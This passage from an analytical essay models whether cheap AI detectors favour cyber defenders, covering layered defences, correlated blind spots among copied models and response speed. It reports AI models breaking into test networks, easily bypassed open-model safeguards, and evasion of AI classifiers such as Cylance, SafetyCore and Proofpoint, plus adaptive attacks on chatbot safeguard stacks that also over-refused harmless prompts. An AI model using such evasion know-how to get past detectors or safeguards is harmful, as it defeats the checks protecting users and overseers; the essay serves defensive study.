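- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender does, and to gain something there.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

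Flaw search can meet all four. Attackers can't use a fixed flaw on machines where the fix is installed, and a program has a limited number of flaws.

Event screening has more trouble with the first two conditions. It looks more like missile defence, which Garfinkel and Dafoe use as a counterexample. In a standard model of a ship under attack, each interceptor has a probability P of destroying the missile it aims at, and a missile that gets through hits the ship with probability Q. If A missiles face D interceptors, then:

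expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A)

With one interceptor per missile, P = 0.9 and Q = 1, the ship takes 10 hits from 100 missiles and 100 hits from 1,000 missiles. Scaling up both sides only helps the attacker. The defender could avoid this by filling the air around the ship with interceptors, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

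A specialist with 90% recall that checks every event is in a similar position. If hostile events on the billion-event network rise from 100 a day to 1,000, the number it misses rises from 10 to 100. The defender can't catch more of them by checking more events, because it already checks them all. Running the same classifier twice on an event doesn't help, since it will return the same result both times.

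### Flaws that the specialist can't see

Even in flaw search, a small specialist may never reach saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that enough effort will uncover every flaw. Suppose instead that the defender's specialist can recognise only a share q of them, however often it runs. This is an invented extension of their model, and its numbers are only illustrative. The defender now finds at most qN flaws:

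E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(qN, D)) ÷ N

Once the defender has found every flaw the specialist can detect, a fraction q of the total, an attacker who finds A flaws at random keeps A × (1 − q) of them on average. If q is 0.8, an attacker who finds 50 flaws keeps about 10.

| Defender's effort | Attacker keeps, if the defender can see every flaw | Attacker keeps, if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 30 |
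| 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 10 |

Cheaper checking can't close this gap. If the price of a check falls by 90%, a defender who could afford 100 units of effort can afford 1,000, but the attacker still keeps 10 flaws. The lower price lets the defender reach the limit sooner without changing it. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 would halve the attacker's share to five, but that requires a model that recognises more kinds of flaw.

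The gap may be worse than the formula suggests, because the attacker doesn't have to search at random. An attacker with a copy of the specialist can run it first, ignore everything it reports and spend all its effort on the other 20 flaws. It could then end up with as many as 20 usable flaws instead of 10. But an attacker whose only tool is the same specialist ends up with none, because the defender has already fixed everything that tool can find.

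Nobody has measured q for a real program. In the test by Simecek and colleagues, ten cheap models all missed the same 11 of 95 flaws, which would put their combined q at about 0.88. The true figure is probably lower, because an AI system had already found all the flaws in that test.

### New flaws and unknown totals

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear during the search, but programmers add new ones all the time. Suppose they add ten a month, and the defender's monthly scan finds a fixed share of all the flaws present. The number left after each scan settles at 40 if that share is 20%, at 10 if it is 50%, and at about one if it is 90%. When checking is cheap, the defender can scan every change before release instead of auditing the program once a year. The defender can also afford repeated passes, which matter if a search often turns up flaws it has already found. If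 each unit of effort hits one of the 100 flaws at random, finding 99 of them takes about 460 units.

Attackers and defenders may also find the same flaws more often than chance would suggest. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than human experts do, and they calculate that this would favour the defender. In the extreme case where both sides put equal effort into identical tools, the attacker would find nothing that the defender had missed. They attribute to the security researcher Eric Rescorla the more pessimistic view that attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaw, so defensive searching achieves little. Both views fit the model. If defenders have found only 1% of a program's flaws, their fixes will spoil only 1% of the attacker's finds.

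It is hard to tell how close real software is to saturation. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and that big technology companies were fixing hundreds in one update. This could mean that developers are working through most of the remaining flaws, or that a huge number remain.

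Comparing two independent searches is one way to estimate N, the total number of flaws. Under the model, a team that finds A flaws and a team that finds D flaws will have about A × D ÷ N in common. If each team finds 50 and they share 25, the program has about 100 flaws. If they share only two, it has about 1,250. Teams that use similar tools will share more finds than independent teams would, so this method can make a program look much closer to saturation than it is.

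### Ten weak defences in a row

A defender who can't find every opening can make attackers get past several defences. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) calculated how well this works when AI lets attackers make many different attempts. Today's worms and botnets repeat one attack, so a target that withstands it once will usually withstand the repeats, but an AI agent could try something new each time.

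Suppose an attack has to get past n defences, each of which fails with probability p. If the defences fail independently, a single attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds (N now counts attempts, not flaws) is:

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

In Lohn's example, an attacker makes five attempts against ten defences, each of which fails 43% of the time. Each attempt has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of getting past all ten, so together the defences stop about 99.9% of such attackers.

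For small probabilities, the number of attempts a defender can withstand is N ≈ L ÷ p^n, where L is the accepted risk, p is each defence's failure rate and n is the number of defences. Each added defence therefore multiplies N by 1 ÷ 0.43, or about 2.3. Adding 17 defences to the original ten would keep the risk at about 0.1% against five million attempts instead of five. The defender could get the same protection from ten defences by reducing each one's failure rate from 43% to 11%. A small, cheap detector that catches only half of all attacks could therefore be useful as one layer among many.

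However, the formula counts only defences that the attack has to pass. Lohn's p includes the chance that a defence is irrelevant, as a spam filter is to somebody logging in with a stolen password. A company may own dozens of detectors while some routes into its network have only one or two. Lohn's example is a website exposed to the internet, which may have little beyond a firewall and a check on what visitors type. If those two defences each fail 43% of the time, at least one of five attempts will succeed 64% of the time, however many detectors the company has elsewhere.

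The defences also have to fail independently. If all ten always failed together, as ten copies of one model nearly would, they would work like a single defence, and an attacker with five attempts would succeed 94% of the time.

False alarms also limit the number of layers. When each layer can block an event on its own, the false positive rates add up, rather than multiplying as they do in a cascade. Ten layers that each block one harmless event in a million would together block about 10,000 harmless events a day on the network with a billion events a day.

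The attacker's attempts may be less varied than Lohn assumes, which would help the defender. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* describes experiments with teams of AI agents in which Anthropic found that agents often act alike where people would do many different things. A thousand attempts by copies of one model may therefore amount to far fewer independent attempts.

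### Attackers who have to make a profit

Lohn's attacker wins by getting in once, but most criminals need more than that. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite poor security. They argue that an attacker who targets millions of people has to make money on average. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would bring in.

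*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* gives the condition for a profitable attack as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain per attack, counting failed ones, and C is the average cost. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money, which is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs an accomplice to forward the money before the bank notices. Each accomplice can be used for only one or two thefts. One botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million.

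A detector can make a profitable scam lose money. Suppose that researching a victim and writing a tailored message takes $20 worth of a criminal's time, that the scam works on one person in 1,000, and that each success brings in $2,000. The average revenue is $2 per target, so the scam loses $18 per target. If a general model does the same work for 50 cents, the scam makes a profit of $1.50 per target. A filter that stops 90% of the messages then cuts the average revenue to 20 cents, and the scam loses 30 cents per target.

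In general, a filter makes an attack unprofitable when:

recall > 1 − (cost per attack ÷ average gain without the filter)

At 50 cents per attack, 75% recall is enough to stop this scam. At five cents, the defender needs 97.5%, and at half a cent, 99.75%. Each tenfold fall in the attacker's cost means the filter can let through only a tenth as many attacks. If an attack cost nothing, Herley points out, defenders would again have to stop every attack. He argues that costs never reach zero, but he wrote before ransomware gangs began collecting large cryptocurrency payments, which victims can't reverse, so getting paid is probably less of an obstacle than it was.

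Attackers also have a base-rate problem. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and the attacker must succeed in one attack in 20 to break even. Herley calculates that the attacker has to find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. If cheap AI lets the attacker break even with one success in 2,000 attacks, the trait only has to be five times more common.

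Some attacks take separate effort for each victim, such as a long conversation to win someone's trust. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who uses them reaches far fewer people than a spammer and has to make up for it by choosing victims worth much more than average. Most people therefore never experience these attacks. General models could change that by doing the individual work at close to the price of spam.

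Wide coverage can therefore stop a mass attacker even when it is far from perfect, because it only has to reduce the average gain from an attack below its cost. It does much less against a spy agency that wants one company's designs, because the agency can afford to lose money on a thousand failed attempts and needs only one to succeed. Only near-complete coverage, or several independent defences on every route, will keep the agency out. A ransomware gang is somewhere in between, since it needs to get into some company but doesn't much care which one, and good coverage may send it to a less protected company.

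### Combining signals from different places

A company's email, logins, laptops and cloud storage are separate surfaces that an attacker can try, and small models make it affordable to put a detector on each. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, modelled whether this keeps pace as the number of surfaces grows. The model compares how much one more unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a breach with how much one more unit of the defender's AI lowers it. A ratio below 1 favours the defender. Writing m for the number of surfaces, the ratio before either side has invested is:

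ratio with m surfaces = ratio with one surface × m^ρ ÷ (1 + γ(m − 1))

The parameter ρ measures how thinly the defender has to spread its capacity to process signals. It is 1 when a fixed capacity has to serve all the surfaces, and 0 when capacity grows with them. The parameter γ is how much the signals from one surface help detection on another, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. Take a defender whose ratio on a single surface is a comfortable 0.5:

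| Surfaces | Fixed capacity, no sharing | Fixed capacity, γ = 0.1 | Fixed capacity, full sharing | Growing capacity, no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A defender with fixed capacity and no sharing across surfaces loses its advantage long before it has ten surfaces to defend. With full sharing, the number of surfaces has no effect, and even a little sharing helps a lot.

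Bono expects ρ to be close to 0 for automated pipelines, where one more surface costs little, and close to 1 for analysts' attention. Small models fit the automated case, which supports using them everywhere. But if people have to review the flags, their time is the fixed capacity, and the first column applies again.

Sharing signals between detectors can also reduce false alarms. Suppose an intruder controls one login session in ten million, and an unusual location is 100 times more common in hijacked sessions than in harmless ones. A session with an unusual location then has about a one in 100,000 chance of being hijacked. If the same session also shows two other signs with the same ratio, such as a huge download and a new rule forwarding all email to an outside address, the chance rises to about one in 11, provided the three signs are unrelated in harmless sessions. Without sharing, three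 separate detectors would each see only one sign, which is too weak to justify an investigation.

Bono describes this as removing the attacker's structural advantage from having many surfaces to try, but that applies to how the defender's next dollar compares with the attacker's, not to the overall risk. If each of 100 surfaces has an independent 1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is still 63%. The same arithmetic can favour the defender once the attacker is inside. An intrusion that takes 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, has a 63% chance of setting off at least one.

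Bono argues that campaigns across several surfaces are more powerful but leave traces on all of them, so a defender who connects the traces pushes attackers towards simpler attacks on one surface, where shared signals don't help. Shared signals also don't help when a supplier's infected software update arrives, but they do help against what the attacker does with it afterwards. In the same model, the more widely a defender deploys a defence, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it.

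Some patterns show up only across many companies, such as when one sender tries the same trick on hundreds of them. Bono argues that companies spend too much on private defences, which partly redirect attackers to someone else, and too little on sharing signals, which would benefit everyone. This part of the argument is informal because the mathematical model has only one defender.

### A break-in for $168

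The original assumption that defenders are fast and cheap while attackers are slow and expensive is less convincing than it was a year ago. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the institute's hardest network so far. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in for the models to find. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

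Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours. AISI and a security company had spent five months building the test network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design.

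*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that no security team was watching the network in the test that produced these prices, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the public version from helping with such attacks. The test therefore measured the cost of finding a route through a well-built network, but not the cost of finding one without setting off an alarm. Specialists that screen events would affect only the second cost.

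The best-protected targets still seem too hard for at least one of the two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite.

Attackers don't always need the best model either. XBOW, a company that uses AI to test websites for flaws, found that cheaper general models had become good enough to be worth running many times. Its head of AI, Albert Ziegler, told CyberScoop that with more time, these models "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". Six months earlier, they would have gone off track during a long task.

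For example, if a hypothetical large model succeeds 60% of the time and costs $100 per run, while a cheap one succeeds 10% of the time and costs $5, then 20 runs of the cheap model also cost $100 and succeed at least once 88% of the time. More runs don't help if the cheap model has no chance of recognising the flaw, so the limit q applies to attackers too.

The models in XBOW's cheap category aren't small, and one of them, GLM-5.2, is huge. But anyone can download it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on attack tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. The open models' safeguards are also easy to bypass.

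Criminals have already begun to use AI tools in their attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the falling cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

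### What advantage the defender keeps

If attackers and defenders can both use small models, low prices alone don't favour the defender. For example, both pay the same amount per file to search open-source software for flaws.

Event screening is different because the defender pays for total traffic, while the attacker pays for each attempt. A specialist that costs $1,000 a day on the billion-event network costs the same whether it faces one attack or a thousand. At $168 per attempt, an attacker who tried six times a day would spend about as much as the defender. This advantage shrinks as attacks get cheaper, but checks are getting cheaper too.

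False alarms waste much less of an attacker's time than a defender's. When a small model wrongly reports a flaw, the attacker tries it and moves on when it fails, whereas the defender may need an expert to rule it out. AISI learned this when it searched its own research systems for weaknesses. It reports that, for less than £150, a frontier model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, and that the whole project used under £1,000 of model time. However, separating the important reports from the rest took the judgement of its most experienced engineers. An unreliable but very cheap model is therefore more useful to an attacker than to a defender, as long as the attacker can test its reports on a private copy of the software. On someone else's live system, each failed attempt is another event the defender could notice.

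A better model can outweigh a defender's greater knowledge of its own systems. In XBOW's tests on websites, GPT-5 missed 40% of vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. A defender who keeps using last year's specialist model may therefore lose the advantage of having the code when an attacker uses a newer model.

Searching first can help the defender more. A software maker can search its code before anyone else sees it, and one fix closes a flaw to every attacker at once. But Bono notes that defenders have to make changes without interrupting service or breaking other software, while attackers can adapt immediately. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, warned for related reasons that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers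 can.

Coverage by small specialist models works best against attackers whose tools find nothing that the defender's tools miss. Most current attackers may fit that description, since the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in the recent AI-assisted attacks were new. Attackers with the best general models can look for flaws that small specialist models miss, so the defender has to search for those flaws with an equally strong model. Open models are four to seven months behind the strongest ones, which gives a defender with access to the strongest models about that long to find and fix the flaws before anyone can look for them with an open model, although attackers who buy illegally resold access to the leading models can start looking sooner.

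## What happens when every copy has the same blind spot

The cheapest way to put a specialist everywhere is to train one and copy it. But identical copies classify the same input the same way, which breaks the fifth premise, that a way past one detector is not a way past all of them. Defenders can try to restore the premise by making their detectors different from one another, changing them often, or keeping some out of attackers' reach.

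Two detectors fail independently if knowing that one missed an attack doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too. If it raises that chance, their failures are partly shared. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that both miss, where p1 and p2 are their separate miss rates:

both miss = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses. It is 1% when ρ is 0, 4.6% when ρ is 0.4, and 10% when ρ is 1, because the second detector then catches nothing that the first one misses.

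### One detector ten times over

Lohn's ten defences each fail 43% of the time. If they fail independently, about 0.1% of attackers who make five attempts get past all ten, but if they are copies of one model and fail together, 94% do.

Copies at different companies cause a different problem. Suppose a thousand companies each run a specialist with 90% recall, and an attacker sends all of them the same new attack. On average it gets into 100 companies whether the specialists are copies or fail independently, but with copies it gets into either all thousand or none.

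The attacker can also keep trying new variants. If each has a 10% chance of passing, the attacker needs about ten tries at one company to find one that works. If all 1,000 companies run copies of the same specialist, that variant also works at the other 999, and the defenders see about nine failed attempts in total. If the specialists fail independently, the attacker has to search again at each company, and the defenders see about 9,000 failed attempts.

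### An attacker who learns from each failure

Lohn also models an attacker who can beat a defence every time after beating it once. A defence that fails with probability p holds (1 − p) ÷ p times on average before it first fails, so this attacker makes about n(1 − p) ÷ p failed attempts before getting past n defences. For the ten weak defences, that is 10 × 0.57 ÷ 0.43, or about 13. An attacker who learns nothing needs about 4,600 attempts on average, because all ten defences have to fail at once.

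Extra defences also help much less against the attacker who learns. Going from 10 defences to 20 raises that attacker's failures from 13 to 27, while the number of attempts the attacker who learns nothing would need rises from 4,600 to 21 million.

The defender can recover by catching the attacker during the campaign. If there are n defences, each attempt to break one succeeds with probability p, and each attempt goes unnoticed with probability u, then the whole campaign goes unnoticed with probability u^(n(1 − p) ÷ p). With a 5% chance of detection per attempt, an attacker who needs only 13 attempts escapes notice about half the time. Harder defences force more attempts. In Lohn's example, 15 defences take about 20 attempts each to break, and the attacker has roughly a one in two million chance of getting past them all unnoticed. Even with 100,000 such attackers, the chance that any of them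 succeeds is under 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% cuts that chance to about one in 100 million. The model assumes that the defender repairs every broken defence after catching an attacker.

### Practising on a private copy

All of this detection happens on the defender's live systems. An attacker with a copy of a detector can test thousands of inputs on it without alerting anyone, then use one that works. The table extends Lohn's example by assuming that the attacker has already practised against some of the 15 defences and can beat them on the first try.

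| Defences the attacker can't practise on | Failed attempts on the live system | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 285 | 1 in 2 million |
| 5 | 95 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 57 | 5% |
| 1 | 19 | 38% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Attackers can practise most easily on models that run on users' own devices, because the operator has already distributed copies. In *SoK*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed attacks on AI models stored on phones and concluded that the existing protections are partial and reduce speed and convenience. They also found that many of the published attacks rely on strong assumptions about how the model is deployed.

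The best-documented case is Cylance, an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether programs were malicious. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber showed that they could make it accept most known malicious files. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that they succeeded with about 85% of the files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests, and warns that even unsophisticated attackers could do it. Cylance released a fix three days after learning of the problem and said the problem was fully fixed, but the center wrote that attackers could almost certainly still evade the remaining model.

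A more recent case is SafetyCore, an Android service that includes a detector for sensitive images. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) showed in *Breaking SafetyCore* that they could extract the model from a device and bypass it, which made the protection ineffective.

Attackers can sometimes copy a model even when it is kept off users' devices. *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records that outsiders could build an imitation of Proofpoint's email classifier from the scores the product revealed, then use it to write emails that the real classifier would rate favourably. A detector that returns only "accept" or "reject" reveals less information.

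### How often different models miss the same attack

Using several different models instead of copies of one helps only if the models miss different attacks, and recent measurements suggest that general models often miss the same ones.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on commands that AI agents might issue, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 commands that a safety check should block. Yang checked them with four language models acting as judges and a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text.

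| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang calculates how many independent layers such results are equivalent to by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the typical miss rate of one check. For the two language models, ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second model adds about a third of a layer. When a verdict of "ask a human" counts as a miss, any two of the models equal 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four together equal only 1.65. The rules plus one model equal 1.9 to 2.1. Adding a model from another company made little difference.

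A detector's own accuracy can also be misleading. An extra pack of rules cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but it caught none of the commands that a group of three language models had missed.

These results support mixing kinds of detector more than mixing brands. But the rules weren't written for cloud services and similar systems, and they missed 53% of the dangerous commands in a collection about those systems. A check that misses about half of the dangerous commands adds little, even if it is independent. Yang also tested a fixed set of commands, with no attacker adapting to the checks, and someone who has read the rules can write a dangerous command that matches none of them.

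Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks against seven safeguards around an older open chatbot. They couldn't show that any particular pair of safeguards shared a weakness, because much of the overlap in failures came from some harmful requests being easier to get answered whatever the safeguard. Still, whenever they could measure the difference, more attacks got through the combined stack than they had estimated from testing each safeguard separately. The stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts, while the separate tests had implied 60%.

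One safeguard in that stack, a guard model, provided most of the protection, but only against one kind of attack. It cut that attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time. Another safeguard, a probe like the ones Anthropic and Google use in their cascades, was good at telling ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it blocked none of the prompts that the attack had adapted to it.

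Tests outside security show similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. However, the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. Two detectors that both miss an attack have always given the same wrong answer, so a defender needs to know how often both miss the same attack.

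*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors that three leading models made on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three equally good models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A defender could take advantage of this by raising an alarm whenever any model flags a threat, but would also get every model's false alarms.

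The evidence for software flaws is mixed. Semgrep's tests had suggested that different models miss different flaws, and *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that each of five models caught some that the others missed. So did versions of one model saved at different stages of training. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), 13 systems between them repaired 98 flaws. Only five of those were repaired by every system, but that count is a poor measure of variety because one weak system can keep it low. A better measure is the number of flaws that only one system could repair, which was 15 of the 98. At least two systems could repair each of the other 83. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found even less variety. Across 14 models and 56 flaws, there were only two flaws that exactly one model could repair.

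*QuiLL* (2025) likewise found that the models it tested mostly detected the same flaws, and that there were some flaws that none of them detected. It attributes this to models handling familiar patterns well and rare ones badly. If so, adding more models trained on similar material won't help much with rare flaws.

Changing what a model examines may help more. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) gave some models the source code and others a map of its structure or of the order in which its steps can run. The models working from source code raised more false alarms but often caught flaws that the others missed. This fits Yang's result, where the check that helped a language model worked in a completely different way.

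### Specialists with the same teacher

Specialists distilled from one large model may all inherit its blind spots, depending partly on the training method.

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught large models to make a mistake, ending a list one item early in about a fifth of their answers, and then distilled small models from them. When the small models learned to reproduce the large models' written answers, they made the mistake about as often as the large models did.

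Li and colleagues also tried newer methods in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities guide each correction. One version, which pushes the student towards whatever the teacher would have written at that point, raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points. Another adjusts each choice roughly in proportion to how often the student already makes it, so a mistake that the student almost never makes gets hardly any push. It raised the error rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. Some students still learned the mistake after longer training, and those that already made it, even occasionally, learned it quickly.

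*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) covers more than 4,000 models trained on images, sound and text. Many student models resembled their teacher only slightly more than separately trained models did. Where the resemblance was strong, the students had copied the teacher's wrong answers more than its right ones.

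Student models distilled from the same teacher also differ from each other. According to *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), these differences grow in proportion to the randomness in the teacher's outputs. A teacher that gives nearly the same verdict every time therefore adds little variety among them.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Mason-Williams and colleagues tested attack detectors, so it is uncertain how often distilled security specialists miss the same attacks. They probably do so often, at least when the operator trains them on the same examples, because they then share the gaps in those examples as well as the teacher's mistakes. An operator can measure this by running two students on the same set of attacks and comparing the rate at which both miss with the product of their separate miss rates.

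### Giving every computer its own detectors

The idea of making each site's detectors different is more than 30 years old. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues argued that a single protection scheme was unlikely to work across many computers, because a way around it on one would work on all of them. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls this paper the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

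Their method detects changes to files that are supposed to stay the same:

1. The computer divides the protected file into short strings of bits.
2. It generates random strings and discards any that resemble a piece of the file. The remaining strings become its detectors.
3. It keeps comparing the file with the detectors. If a piece of the file now resembles one of them, something has changed.

Because the strings are random, every computer gets a different set. If the sets are independent, the chance that all of them miss a change is one set's miss rate raised to the power of the number of computers. In one of the paper's settings, a single detector has about a 5% chance of detecting a random change. A computer with 46 detectors should detect 91% of changes, but it detected 84% in an experiment. Forrest and colleagues calculate that a hundred computers with one detector each would together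 detect at least 98%.

That last figure is the chance that at least one of the hundred computers notices. Each computer alone misses 95% of changes, compared with 9% for the computer with 46 detectors. Forrest and colleagues describe this drawback as "a somewhat higher chance of intrusion at any one site", which is an understatement here. The arrangement protects the group against an attack that reaches many members, as long as the computer that notices can warn the rest, but it does little to protect a single computer that an attacker specifically wants to get into.

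Random strings are also much easier to vary than trained models. A security company giving each customer a different model would have to train, test and maintain every one. The measurements of general models suggest that many of these models would still miss the same attacks. It would probably help more to use a few detectors that examine different things, such as a message's wording, its sender's history and the site it links to.

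Variety can also reduce users' trust. Apple (2021) planned to check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a list of known child abuse images. It would give every device in the world the same software and list, so that outside researchers could confirm that nobody was secretly getting a different version. Giving each device a different detector would have made that much harder to check. Apple withdrew the proposal after strong criticism, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that its matching program, NeuralHash, is still on all its devices for an undisclosed purpose.

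### Retraining and second checks

Frequently replacing the model makes what an attacker has learned about it outdated. Suppose an attacker needs two days to find a way past each new version. With weekly updates, the attacker has a working method for five days out of seven. With daily updates, the attacker never has one, provided each version closes the old gaps and the attacker has to start over.

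The second condition is doubtful. Retraining on mostly the same data may leave the same weakness, as the CERT Coordination Center feared with Cylance, and attackers receive each update as soon as other users do. Every new version also needs a test for false alarms, and measuring a rate as low as one in ten million takes tens of millions of harmless events. An operator that updates daily has little time to notice that a new model blocks something important.

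A second check on a server is harder for attackers to practise against, and the operator can change it faster. SecurityWeek reported that Cylance had already updated its cloud systems when the company announced that customers' computers would get the new software over the next few days. The drawbacks are the delay in sending data to the server and waiting for a reply, the computing bill, and the loss of privacy when data leaves the device.

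Apple's plan included a second, independent matching program on its servers, which would examine only images that the devices had already flagged. That protects people against false accusations, including deliberately engineered ones, but it can't catch an image that the first program missed. The blog Educated Guesswork noted that Apple's design assumed nobody would seriously try to evade it, since anyone could just switch off iCloud photo uploads. To catch attackers who do try, the server has to examine at least a random sample of the items that the device cleared.

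The CERT Coordination Center recommended a second check for Cylance's customers too, but on the mail server or web filter that a downloaded file usually passes through before it reaches the computer. A detector there can catch a file that the one on the computer misses. The center also advised security companies to keep using traditional rules and signatures alongside machine learning.

### Sharing alarms

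When one company catches an attack, it can send the details to all the others, which can then block the attack even if their own detectors would have missed it. Lohn's model leaves this out, so it understates how much a single catch can help.

Companies can share a warning only after one of them notices the attack, and identical detectors all miss the same attacks. Suppose that a thousand companies run the same specialist and an attacker has found a way past it. If they have no other checks, none of them will notice the attack or warn the rest. But suppose each company also has a different check that is too weak to protect it reliably, with an independent 1% chance of noticing the attack. The attack will then reach about 100 companies on average before one catches it, and the other 900 or so can block it once they are warned.

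The attacker can respond by attacking all thousand companies at once or by changing the attack slightly for each. Sharing alarms can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly reports a popular software update as malicious and the others block it automatically, thousands of computers go without the update. Having a person confirm each alarm first would avoid that but give the attacker more time. The companies also have to reveal something about their own traffic, and an attacker who can read the shared alarms learns which methods no longer work.

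## When speed decides the outcome and when it does not

The sixth premise is that a specialist's verdict comes soon enough to change the outcome. This depends on the deadline, the moment after which the defender can neither prevent nor undo the harm. If a thief uses a stolen password to copy a customer database, the deadline passes when the copy leaves the organization's network. If the thief makes a bank transfer instead, it passes when the bank can no longer recall the money.

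### Detecting, deciding and acting

A defender has to notice an attack, decide what to do and then do it, and a fast model shortens only the first step. The invented figures below compare a model that takes 10 seconds to reach a verdict with one that takes 10 milliseconds. In two rows, people take half an hour to investigate and contain the attack. In the other two, software disconnects the affected computer within a second.

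| Response | Detecting | Deciding and acting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model, people respond | 10 s | 30 min | 30 min 10 s |
| Fast model, people respond | 0.01 s | 30 min | 30 min |
| Slow model, automatic response | 10 s | 1 s | 11 s |
| Fast model, automatic response | 0.01 s | 1 s | 1.01 s |

A model that is a thousand times faster cuts the total time by 91% when the response is automatic, but only by about half a percent when people respond.

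Even a large percentage saving is worthless if both totals beat the deadline, or if neither does. The faster model changes the outcome only when:

fast detection + deciding + acting < deadline < slow detection + deciding + acting

When people handle the response, saving ten seconds changes the outcome only if the deadline falls within one particular ten-second window, half an hour after the attack began. Some harm has no single deadline because it builds up steadily, as when ransomware encrypts one file after another. In those cases the loss is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the response time, so every second saved reduces it.

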